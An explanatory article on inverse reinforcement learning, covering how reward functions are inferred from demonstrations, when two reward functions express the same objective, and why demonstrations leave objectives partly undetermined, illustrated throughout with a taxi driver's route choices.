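# Comparing the objectives behind demonstrations: reward functions, utilities and logical rules

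## How an objective is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person or machine is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. This record, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. The demonstrator can be a taxi driver, a surgeon or a robot, and counts as an expert only where there is reason to assume skill. The inferred objective is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. Researchers have worked on inferring a single objective since the late 1990s, but comparing two objectives is a newer and less settled problem. Recording two drivers in the same city, or applying two methods to one driver's trips, produces two tables of numbers, and it is far from obvious what it would mean for them to agree.

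### A small decision problem

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) gives the textbook definitions. Suppose a taxi driver is returning to the depot. From a junction, she can take a toll road straight there, or take a back road to a village and then drive on to the depot. The states are the junction, the village and the depot. The actions are taking the toll road, taking the back road and driving on from the village. A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. In this example each action always leads to the same state, but in general an action has a probability of leading to each state. For instance, the back road might flood one day in ten and send her back to the junction.

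Now the rewards. Say the toll road has a reward of −5 and each of the two legs of the back road a reward of −2, with nothing more to gain or lose at the depot. A policy fixes which action to take in each state, or with what probability. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value. The return of a course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

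G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the toll road returns −5 and the back road returns −2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −3.8, so the back road is optimal. Regret is how far a behaviour's expected return falls short of the optimal return. A driver who takes the toll road has a regret of 1.2, and one who tosses a coin at the junction has an expected regret of 0.6. Regret depends on both the behaviour and the reward function used to judge it, so we can also measure how much a policy that is optimal under one reward function loses under another.

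A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole courses of events, and the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. The return is a utility function built up step by step, but many utility functions can't be broken down into steps. Suppose the driver likes variety and wants to go home by whichever road she did not take in the morning. A reward for the step "take the toll road" can express this preference only if the state also records the morning's route. Writing an objective as a reward function therefore assumes something about how value adds up over time. Researchers use the words "reward" and "utility" loosely, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses both for the same quantity. An objective can also be a logical formula, which assigns no numbers and which a course of events either satisfies or violates.

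### Three classic answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy by trial and error. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Stuart Russell stated the problem this way in 1998, and Ramachandran and Amir repeat his statement in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Toussaint's lecture slides, *Inverse RL* (2024), give two reasons to infer the reward function rather than simply copy the behaviour. A reward function carries over to quite different settings, where it leads to a different policy, and a machine that optimises it may end up better than the demonstrator.

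*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. A candidate reward function must therefore make the demonstrated policy at least as good as every other, a requirement that can be written as a set of linear inequalities. For a driver who takes the back road, the only inequality is 1.9b ≥ r, where r is the reward of the toll road and b is the reward of one leg of the back road. If b is −2, any r of −3.8 or less satisfies it. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, but makes all routes equally good and so doesn't explain the driver's choice. To choose among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, Ng and Russell added a heuristic that favours a large gap between the demonstrated policy and the alternatives and penalises large rewards. Standard linear programming finds the resulting reward quickly. Unless the penalty is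 heavy, however, the inferred dislike of the toll road will be as strong as the researcher's limit on rewards allows, so its size will come from that limit rather than from the driver.

Ramachandran and Amir argued in 2007 that a typical set of demonstrations holds too little information to identify a single reward function, so they inferred a probability distribution over reward functions instead. The researcher starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward function is beforehand, and updates it with Bayes' rule on each recorded action. The update requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how an objective produces actions. In their model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q(s, a)), where Q is the return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, and α represents the researcher's confidence in the demonstrator's skill. With α = 1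 the taxi driver takes the back road about 77% of the time, and with α = 5 more than 99%. Suppose the researcher uses α = 1 and considers −5 and −3 equally likely for the toll road. One trip by the back road raises the probability of −5 from 50% to 71%, and three trips raise it to 94%. Ng and Russell's older method is a special case in which the demonstrator is optimal and the researcher knows the whole policy. Their answer is then the most probable reward function under a prior that favours values near zero.

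Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole routes. Each road has features, such as its miles of interstate or the left turns on the way, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The researcher looks for a probability distribution over routes whose average features equal those of the recorded trips. Many distributions meet this condition, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because any other would build in preferences that the data don't support. When each action has only one possible result, the probability of a route under this distribution is proportional to exp(its total reward). To fit the weights, the researcher starts with a guess, then repeatedly computes the average features of the routes the weights predict and adjusts the weights until those averages match the recorded ones. The fitted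 policy then earns as much as the demonstrator did under the demonstrator's true reward, provided that reward is a weighted sum of the same features, but the fitted weights may differ from the demonstrator's.

The last two approaches both allow for mistakes, but they can infer different objectives from the same demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, where two of the routes share their first stretch of road. In their own model, each route has a probability of one third. Under a model of single actions, like that of Ramachandran and Amir, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads and only later between the two branches of one of them, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. A researcher who saw drivers use all three routes equally often would conclude from the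 first model that they are indifferent, and from the second that they have some dislike of the separate route.

How much this matters in practice is harder to say. Ziebart and colleagues tried both models on GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over 100,000 miles of driving, and described each route by 22 features. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven. The figure for the action-based model was 77.3%, and a model that simply picks the fastest road managed 72.4%. They report the improvement as statistically significant, and their model also gave the recorded routes a clearly higher probability. Still, a gap of a point and a half in predicted distance is a thin basis for deciding which set of road costs the drivers had in their heads. (They also fitted one set of costs to all 25 drivers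 together, so whether the drivers differed among themselves never came up.)

The maximum-entropy approach needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that spreading probability over whole trajectories counts randomness in the world as well as in the demonstrator's choices, which biases the model towards risky actions. The corrected version counts only the randomness in the choices. This is equivalent to assuming that the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for varying their actions. Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. Others had scaled it up to high-dimensional control problems, while the Bayesian approach had worked only in fairly simple ones.

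A method can also learn rewards from choices. A person compares two short pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and the method searches for a reward function under which the chosen pieces tend to score higher. Most of this work scores a piece by the sum of its rewards, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that regret predicted people's choices better.

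### Why watching the behaviour is not enough

The natural way to check an inferred reward function is to train a policy on it and see what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, a rollout being one run of a trained policy, and notes that earlier work usually relied on it. The method takes a lot of computation, and its results can mislead. If training fails, a correct reward function may look bad, which is a false negative. There can also be a false positive, where the policy does what the user wanted even though the reward function is wrong. This is probably the more dangerous error, because good behaviour gives people little reason to look for a fault.

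Gleave and colleagues illustrate the false positive with three places, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both rankings send the agent to A, so no one can tell them apart by observation while A is open. If A becomes unreachable, the user would want the agent to go to B, but it goes to C, the place the user likes least. If the three places are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the user, the agent's regret is 0 while A is open and rises to 1 when A closes, the maximum possible when only B and C remain.

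A change in how reliably actions work can have the same effect. In another example from the same paper, two reward functions on a three-by-three grid have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If there is a serious risk of slipping, the best policy under one of them becomes a detour along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but keeps the agent away from a square with a penalty of 4.

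These are constructed cases, but Gleave and colleagues also found the problem in an experiment. They used PointMaze, a simulation in which a point mass has to get round a wall to a goal. One of the methods they tested was adversarial IRL, which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator alongside a reward model that learns to tell the two apart. Two versions of this method produced policies that earned −5.43 and −5.05 under the true reward, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward itself (−5.19). Anyone judging the learned rewards by these policies would have approved them. But new policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards, in the same maze, earned −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues think the learned rewards were reasonable along the paths the first policies took and unreliable elsewhere. Bad training could in principle also produce such low scores from good rewards,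 but a direct comparison of the reward functions also put both of them far from the true one.

Human demonstrators add a further difficulty because they act under different constraints. Suppose two drivers have identical rewards and both prefer the toll road, but only one has a toll pass. They will take different roads. An observer who sees only their behaviour would infer that they want different things, and could not distinguish the driver without a pass from one who prefers the road through the village.

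Comparing the objectives themselves number by number will not work either. If every reward in the taxi example is doubled, the new reward function is far from the old one, although the back road is still the best way home. Ramachandran and Amir used this kind of distance, between the estimated and true rewards, as one of two measures of success when they tested their method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The other was the value that the resulting policy loses, and their method did much better than Ng and Russell's on both. A comparison first has to establish when two reward functions with different numbers express the same objective. If they express different ones, it also has to measure how far apart they are, in a unit that is meaningful for behaviour, and determine whether the recorded demonstrations are enough to distinguish them.

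## When two reward functions express the same objective

Economists settled a simpler version of this question for utility functions. Suppose a driver ranks three evenings: getting home by six is best, getting home by seven is second and spending the night in the cab is worst. Any numbers in the right order represent this ranking, so 10, 1 and 0 work as well as 10, 6 and 0. Choices between gambles narrow down the numbers. A coin toss between the best and worst evenings has an expected utility of 5 in both cases. A driver with utilities 10, 6 and 0 would rather be home by seven for certain, while one with utilities 10, 1 and 0 would toss the coin. Two utility functions U and V lead to the same choices among all gambles exactly when V = aU + b for some positive a and some b. This result goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

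The reason is easy to see. For the first driver, getting home by seven is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best evening and a 40% chance of the worst. Anyone who makes the same choices must be indifferent at the same 60%, so the middle evening has to lie 60% of the way from the worst to the best on their scale too. Only the two end points remain free, and fixing them amounts to picking a zero and a unit. (Whether one driver's unit can be compared with another's is a separate problem.)

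### Three harmless changes to a reward function

Reward functions can change in more ways than this without changing the objective, because they spread value over many steps and only the expected total affects which behavior is best. The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The return of every course of events is multiplied by that number too, so their ranking stays the same.

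Adding a constant to every reward can change which route is better. In the taxi example, the toll road had a reward of −5 and each leg of the back road −2, which gave returns of −5 and −3.8 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Adding −3 to each of these three rewards changes the returns to −8 and −9.5. The toll road now has the higher return, only because it takes fewer steps. But if the driver also receives −3 on every step she spends at the depot, forever, each route loses exactly 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and the back road's return is still 1.2 higher.

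The second harmless change, potential shaping, came out of attempts to make learning easier. People who train agents often add small rewards as hints, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm, working on a simulated bicycle in 1998, rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the fault. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the hint adds 3 to every step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now earn a total of 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for ever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

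The slides present the remedy of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which is to take the hint back whenever the agent retreats. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward of every transition. Over a course of events s₀, s₁, …, s_T the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

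The potentials in the middle cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. When γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches 0 as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory from s₀. If the process stops at a final state, as the taxi trip does at the depot, setting the potential there to 0 also removes the final term.

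Shaping can make a reward function unrecognisable. If the village has a potential of −20 and the junction and depot have 0, the first leg of the back road has a reward of −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, and the second has −2 + 20 = 18. Anyone reading these numbers would think the driver hates reaching the village and loves leaving it, but the return of the back road is still −20 + 0.9 × 18 = −3.8. If each state's potential is instead the best return available from it, which is −3.8 at the junction and −2 at the village, both legs of the back road have a reward of 0 and the toll road has −1.2, which is the regret of taking it. Klassen points out that this potential would make learning easy, though computing it requires solving the problem first.

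Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added term without this form changes the optimal policy for some reward function in some environment. Adding a constant c to every reward does have this form, as Gleave and colleagues note, because it is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1).

The third change is redistribution over next states. Suppose a driver at a taxi rank can accept the next passenger, who is equally likely to want the airport or the town centre. One reward function gives 2 for the airport and 0 for the town centre, and another gives 1 for either. The expected reward for accepting is 1 under both. The driver can't choose the passenger, so no policy can get the 2 without risking the 0. In general, two reward functions differ by redistribution if they give the same expected reward over the possible next states for every state and action. Rewards for transitions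 that never happen can therefore take any value. If the toll road never leads to the village, for example, a reward of a million for taking it and arriving there would make no difference.

### The same best policy, or the same ranking of all policies

In a fixed environment, two reward functions could naturally be said to express the same objective if they have the same optimal policies, or if they rank all policies in the same order. The second condition implies the first, but not vice versa.

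Adding a coast road to the taxi example shows the gap. Suppose its return is −6 under one reward function and −60 under another, while the other two roads have the same returns under both. Both functions rank the three roads in the same order, with the back road best. But a driver could also toss a coin to choose between the back road and the coast road. Her expected return would be −4.9 under the first function, slightly better than the toll road's −5, and −31.9 under the second, which is far worse. Policies that randomise make the distances between the roads' returns matter as well as their order, as gambles do in utility theory.

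*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* describes every change that keeps the optimal policies. Skalse (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restates the result. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its new optimal value. Then choose rewards so that the expected value of

reward + γψ(next state)

equals ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and falls short of it for every other action. The size of the shortfall is up to you. The toll road can be worse than the back road by 1.2 or by 1,200, and the optimal policy will be the same.

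Ranking all policies alike is a much stricter condition. Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that, in a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if a combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states turns one into the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

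One direction follows from how each transformation affects expected return. Redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, shaping lowers every return by the same amount (the average potential of the starting states), and scaling multiplies every return by the same positive number. So if J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under the two reward functions, J₁(π) = aJ₂(π) + b for constants a > 0 and b, and both reward functions rank policies in the same order.

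To prove the other direction, we first list how often each policy makes each transition, counting later occurrences for less according to the discount factor. Multiplying each entry by its reward and summing gives the expected return, which is therefore linear in the list. As with utilities, this means two reward functions can produce the same order only if J₁ = aJ₂ + b. Skalse then counts dimensions to show that no other change to the rewards preserves the order. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 entries. Redistribution can change it in 360 independent directions and shaping in another 10. The lists for different policies vary in only 30 directions, and 360 + 10 + 30 = 400, which leaves no direction for another change that preserves the order. Although the table has 400 entries, the ranking depends only on the proportions among 30 numbers.

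### What survives a change of environment

The theorem holds for one environment at a time. Shaping remains harmless when the environment's probabilities change, because its terms telescope within each course of events, however likely that course is. Scaling also remains harmless. Redistribution preserves only an average that depends on how likely each next state is, so it may not be harmless in another environment.

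If the driver at the taxi rank can also go home, which is worth 1.5, she should do so under both reward functions, because accepting a passenger is worth only 1. But if a trade fair opens and nine passengers in ten want the airport, accepting is worth 1.8 under the reward function that pays 2 or 0 and still 1 under the other. She should then accept under the first and go home under the second. When the rewards are large, even a slight change in the probabilities can change which choice is better. Payments of 1,000 and −998 also average 1 when the two destinations are equally likely, but the average rises to about 21 if the chance of the airport rises to 51%.

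Skalse gives an example in which two equivalent reward functions become exact opposites when the environment changes. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around, and its moves are unreliable. When it tries to go right, it ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three outcomes. The other gives 3 for above right and −1 for each of the other two, an average of 1/3. The rewards for going left are the same with the signs reversed, and going up or down averages 0 under both. The two functions therefore rank all policies the same way and differ only in scale once redistribution is taken into account. If the moves become reliable, the first function gives 1 for going right and −1 for going left, while the second gives −1 for going right and 1 for going left.

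Shaping has its own weakness because it depends on the discount factor. The shaped taxi rewards of −20 and 18 were built for a γ of 0.9. With a γ of 0.8, the back road returns −20 + 0.8 × 18 = −5.6, so the toll road becomes the better choice. Under the original rewards, the back road would return −3.6 and still be best. Skalse makes the same point with a network of the same shape, and shows that a large enough potential can reverse the best choice even when the two discount factors are very close.

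A definition of equivalence that holds in any environment must therefore exclude redistribution. Gleave and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent only if they differ by scaling and shaping, with the discount factor fixed. This definition also agrees with utility theory. Skalse proves that two reward functions lead to the same preferences among all gambles over whole courses of events from a given start exactly when they differ by scaling and shaping. Their returns then satisfy G₂ = aG₁ + b for every such course, which is the condition economists use for utilities.

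This is slightly stricter than ranking all policies alike in every possible environment. In Skalse's counterexample, only one action in one state earns a reward. The first reward function gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another, and the second reverses these values. Whatever the probabilities of staying and moving are, each function gives the action a fixed positive average reward. Both therefore rank policies by how often they take the action, and agree in every environment. They disagree only about whether staying is better than moving, and the agent can't choose between those outcomes.

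### Why the raw difference misleads

Straight-line distance is a poor test of whether two reward functions express the same objective. The three rewards in the taxi example, −5, −2 and −2, can be treated as a point in space. Multiplying them by 100 moves the point by about 569 but leaves the objective unchanged. Dividing them by 100 gives (−0.05, −0.02, −0.02), which is only 0.11 away from its negative, (0.05, 0.02, 0.02), even though one makes the back road best and the other the toll road. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that, in general, a reward function can be arbitrarily far from a positive multiple of itself, and a tiny reward function can be arbitrarily close to its negative.

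Rescaling every reward function to the same length before measuring handles the two cases above, but it fails with shaping. After rescaling, the original rewards and the shaped version, −5, −20 and 18, are 1.28 apart out of a maximum of 2, even though they express the same objective. Shaping can also make different objectives look alike. Adding the same shaping term to both of the tiny, opposed reward functions turns each into roughly 0, −18 and 20. After rescaling they are about 0.004 apart, but the best road under each is still different. A distance measure therefore has to remove the harmless changes first, by replacing each reward function with a standard representative of all its equivalents (canonicalisation), and only then compare sizes.

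### Choosing a notion of sameness

Which notion to use depends on what the reward function is for. To predict what a demonstrator will do next in the same environment, it is enough to know which actions are optimal if she always acts optimally. If she makes mistakes, prediction requires more than that, and even the ranking of policies is not enough, because the scale of the rewards also matters. Under the model in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, the taxi driver took the back road about 77% of the time. Doubling all her rewards while keeping everything else the same raises the figure to 92%. Scaling doesn't change her objective, but it changes how consistently she pursues it under this model. Shaping and redistribution don't affect the prediction, since they never alter the difference in value between two actions in the same state.

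In theory, two reward functions with the same optimal policies are interchangeable for optimisation in a fixed environment. In practice, training often stops short of the optimum, and the result then depends on how the reward function ranks suboptimal policies. If the coast road scores −60 under the true reward function and −6 under the learned one, an agent that occasionally takes it looks nearly perfect in training but does badly under the true function. This can't happen if both functions rank all policies the same way. Shaping is also safe here. Klassen notes that it preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, because it shifts the value of every policy equally. It can still make a large difference to how quickly an agent learns. The course notes *Reward Shaping* cite a 2003 result by Wiewiora that adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates brings the same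 advantages, which suggests that shaping acts more like an improvement to those estimates than a change of goal.

Transfer to a new environment requires the strict notion, which lets equivalent reward functions differ only by scaling and shaping, and even that assumes that the discount factor stays the same. The strict notion also suits anyone who is studying what a person wants rather than how she behaves on one set of roads. Skalse draws a similar line between imitation, where a wrong reward function does no harm as long as it helps to copy the behaviour, and the study of someone's preferences, where it has to be right. The usual methods, however, cannot identify a reward function that precisely. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that methods based on noisy choice recover a reward function with the right ranking of policies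 when the behavioural model is correct. But that ranking applies to the environment in which the demonstrator acted, and Skalse shows that it can be badly wrong in another.

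## What demonstrations leave undetermined

If a researcher assumes that drivers are perfectly rational, no amount of driving data can rule out a reward of zero for every step, because that reward makes every behaviour optimal. A zero reward is implausible, but the researcher needs something besides the data to exclude it. This situation, in which the data narrow the objective to a set of candidates rather than a single one, is called partial identifiability.

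In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) distinguish estimating the demonstrator's policy from inferring a reward from that policy. Recording more trips makes the policy easier to estimate, but the reward stays ambiguous even for a researcher who knows the policy exactly. An IRL method still returns only one of the possible reward functions, and which one it returns depends on the method. Two researchers using different methods can therefore report different objectives for the same driver, and one method can report the same objective for two drivers who want different things.

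### What each behavioural model recovers

The set of candidate objectives is largest when the researcher assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, because the best action can then be better than the others by any amount. Skalse proves that even a researcher who knows every optimal action in every state can recover the set of optimal policies but, outside a few special cases, not how the other policies rank. Real demonstrations usually reveal less. If two roads are equally good and the driver always takes the same one out of habit, an observer can't tell the tie from a strict preference, and so can't recover the full set of optimal policies.

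A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward. In Ramachandran and Amir's model of noisy choice, known as the Boltzmann model, the taxi driver took the back road about 77% of the time when α was 1. An observer can work out how much worse the toll road is by taking the natural logarithm of the odds, 77 to 23, which gives about 1.2. A driver who never makes mistakes shows only that the toll road is worse. The observer must know α, however, because larger rewards and a higher α have the same effect on the driver's choices. Skalse proves that when α is known, the candidate reward functions differ only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, neither of which changes the ranking of policies in the demonstrator's environment.

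The corrected maximum-entropy model leaves the same ambiguity. Cao and colleagues wrote down the whole set of candidates for it. Take the observed policy π and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

produces exactly that policy, where λ is the weight of the model's bonus for varied actions (λ = 1 corresponds to α = 1). The chosen numbers turn out to be the values of the states, counting the bonus, and every reward function that fits the policy has this form. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so 10 remain free.

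In the taxi example, three different reward functions all lead the driver to take the back road 77% of the time. The log probabilities of taking the back road and the toll road are −0.26 and −1.46. With v held at 0 for the depot, setting it to −3.54 for the junction and −2 for the village gives back the original rewards, −5 for the toll road and −2 for each leg of the back road. These describe a driver who dislikes driving. Setting both to 0 gives −1.46 for the toll road, −0.26 for the first leg and 0 for the second, which describes a driver who mildly dislikes tolls. Setting them to 0 and 10 leaves the toll road at −1.46 but gives the two legs −9.26 and 10, which describes a driver who strongly dislikes the road to the village and strongly likes the road out of it.

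The zero reward is no longer a candidate, since it would make the driver choose each road half the time. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) object that many authors cite the constant reward as proof that IRL is hopeless, although it cannot explain all behaviour under maximum entropy. They define weak identification as recovering the total reward of each course of events, up to a constant for each starting state. Strong identification recovers the reward of every action, up to one constant for all of them. They prove that weak identification always succeeds for a maximum-entropy demonstrator who always starts in the same state, if each action in a given state always has the same result.

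Demonstrations can fail to identify the reward when the outcomes of actions are random. In one counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state is worth 10 more than the rest. The demonstrator cannot reach that state more often by choosing differently, so she acts completely at random, just as she would under a constant reward.

Strong identification is harder even without randomness. Suppose a driver alternates between outward and return trips, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Adding 9 to the reward of every outward trip and subtracting 10 from every return trip doesn't change her behaviour, because the discounted changes cancel over each round trip (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). Cao and colleagues use this kind of adjustment to show when identification fails. A known deadline can help. On the last step, the odds between two actions depend only on their immediate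 rewards and any known final reward. Choices at earlier steps then relate the rewards in different states. Cao and colleagues show that a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough to recover a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant, if actions have fixed results and the demonstrator can stay put in the starting state and reach every other state from it within d steps. The observer has to see many complete runs, though, because the policy now changes as the deadline approaches.

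Skalse measures a set of candidates by its diameter, the largest distance between any two members, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the environment of the demonstration, the diameter is 0 for both noisy models. For the optimal model it depends on the policy observed, and Skalse expects it often to be large. In any other environment it is 1 for all three models. A slightly different transition probability in one state is enough, and so is a slightly different discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. A diameter of 1 describes the worst case. It means the demonstrations don't exclude two reward functions that are as far apart as possible, though a method may well return neither of them.

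### Several demonstrators with one reward

If one environment leaves too many candidates, the obvious step is to look at another. Suppose a second taxi driver has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9. She takes the back road 80.2% of the time, which puts its advantage at 1.4 instead of 1.2. Write r for the toll road and b₁ and b₂ for the legs of the back road:

b₁ + 0.9b₂ − r = 1.2

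b₁ + 0.8b₂ − r = 1.4

Subtracting gives 0.1b₂ = −0.2, so the second leg has a reward of −2. This rules out the driver who loves the road out of the village. The toll road's reward must also be 3 lower than the first leg's, but we can't find either reward separately, because adding the same amount to both options at the junction never changes a choice.

Cao and colleagues give the general condition for identifying a reward from two demonstrators who share it but differ in their environments or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same wrong reward, because that wrong reward would explain both demonstrators.

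Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The formula for the candidate rewards must give the same answer for both experts, which yields one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the value of each state to each expert, so |S| states give 2|S| unknowns. The shared reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves only one degree of freedom.

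All 100 random environments tested, each with 18 states and 5 actions, reached the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, two experts were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, whether they differed in how often their moves went astray or in their discount factors.

Some rewards can't be identified from demonstrations, however many experts provide them. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one that depends only on its own past, so the agent can't influence it. The weather is an example. In the taxi example, a driver who enjoys rain gets that enjoyment whichever road she takes, so her driving can't reveal it.

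The same feature makes the ambiguity less harmful, because a taste for rain doesn't affect which road is best. In a grid with wind and 400 states, four experts who had faced different winds did not identify the reward, and further experts added nothing, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind distribution. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with exogenous productivity shocks, the rank was 552 and identifying the reward required 799, yet the recovered reward gave the right behaviour when the shocks became much more variable. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the method recovered the weights exactly. This restriction assumes that nothing else matters to the firm.

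All of these experts were simulated, and the results would be much harder to get from people. In the taxi example, all the added information comes from the difference between 76.9% and 80.2%. If the researcher records 79% for the second driver, the inferred reward for the second leg is −1.25 instead of −2. Cao and colleagues warn about this kind of sensitivity, and Rolland and colleagues work out how large a margin the rank test needs when the transition probabilities are estimated.

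The researcher must also know the discount factors. Someone who believes that the second driver's is 0.85 rather than 0.95 will infer −4 for the second leg instead of +4. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports that, in a toy environment with two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. With the full set of experts in each test environment, only the true discount factors fitted.

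The more serious difficulty is that these methods assume the experts share a reward, when a comparison of objectives is supposed to find out whether they do. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows that sometimes no single reward explains both experts, in which case either their rewards differ or the behavioural model is wrong. This can't happen in the taxi example, because two equations in three unknowns always have a solution. It is safer to observe each demonstrator in several environments and infer her reward from her own behaviour alone. Rolland and colleagues mention a version of this in which one expert adapts as her environment changes over time.

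### Values and planning errors

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows how the demonstrator turns her reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns reward into behaviour a planner, which includes all of a person's biases and mistakes.

1. Behaviour depends on both a reward function and a planner, and an observer sees neither.
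2. Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, if only the one that produces it whatever the reward is.
3. A researcher might hope to break the tie by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward.
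4. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A person might want nothing and act by rote. She might get a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does, and look no further than the next action. Or she might get −1 for whatever she does and always choose the worst action. Each explanation takes a description of her policy and a few more lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself, because running any planner on its reward gives the policy.
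5. The sensible explanation is longer, because it must also record how strong each bias is in each situation. It would have to cover, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

A preference for simplicity therefore leads to an absurd account of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the last premise is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't settle them. But much of the argument holds without this premise. Behaviour stays the same if the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. For example, a driver who always takes the toll road may like it and plan well, or may hate it and get every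 decision exactly wrong, and the second explanation is hardly longer than the first.

An explanation that is "hardly longer" can still be much less probable. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, ten bits make a factor of about 1,000, so simplicity might strongly favour the sensible account. Depending on the programming language, it might also favour the perverse one, and no observation could correct that. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every environment, so their relative probability never changes. This matters for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, because it has to choose between helping her onto the toll road and keeping her off it. It would hardly matter for two physical theories with identical predictions, since either could be used to make them.

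Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting computing time as well doesn't rule out the absurd explanations, although two of the three remain only if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the length of the planner or the reward alone doesn't work either, because each absurd explanation makes at least one of the two trivial. Requiring the two to be of similar length excludes all three, but it allows mixtures that use one absurd explanation in half of the states and another in the rest.

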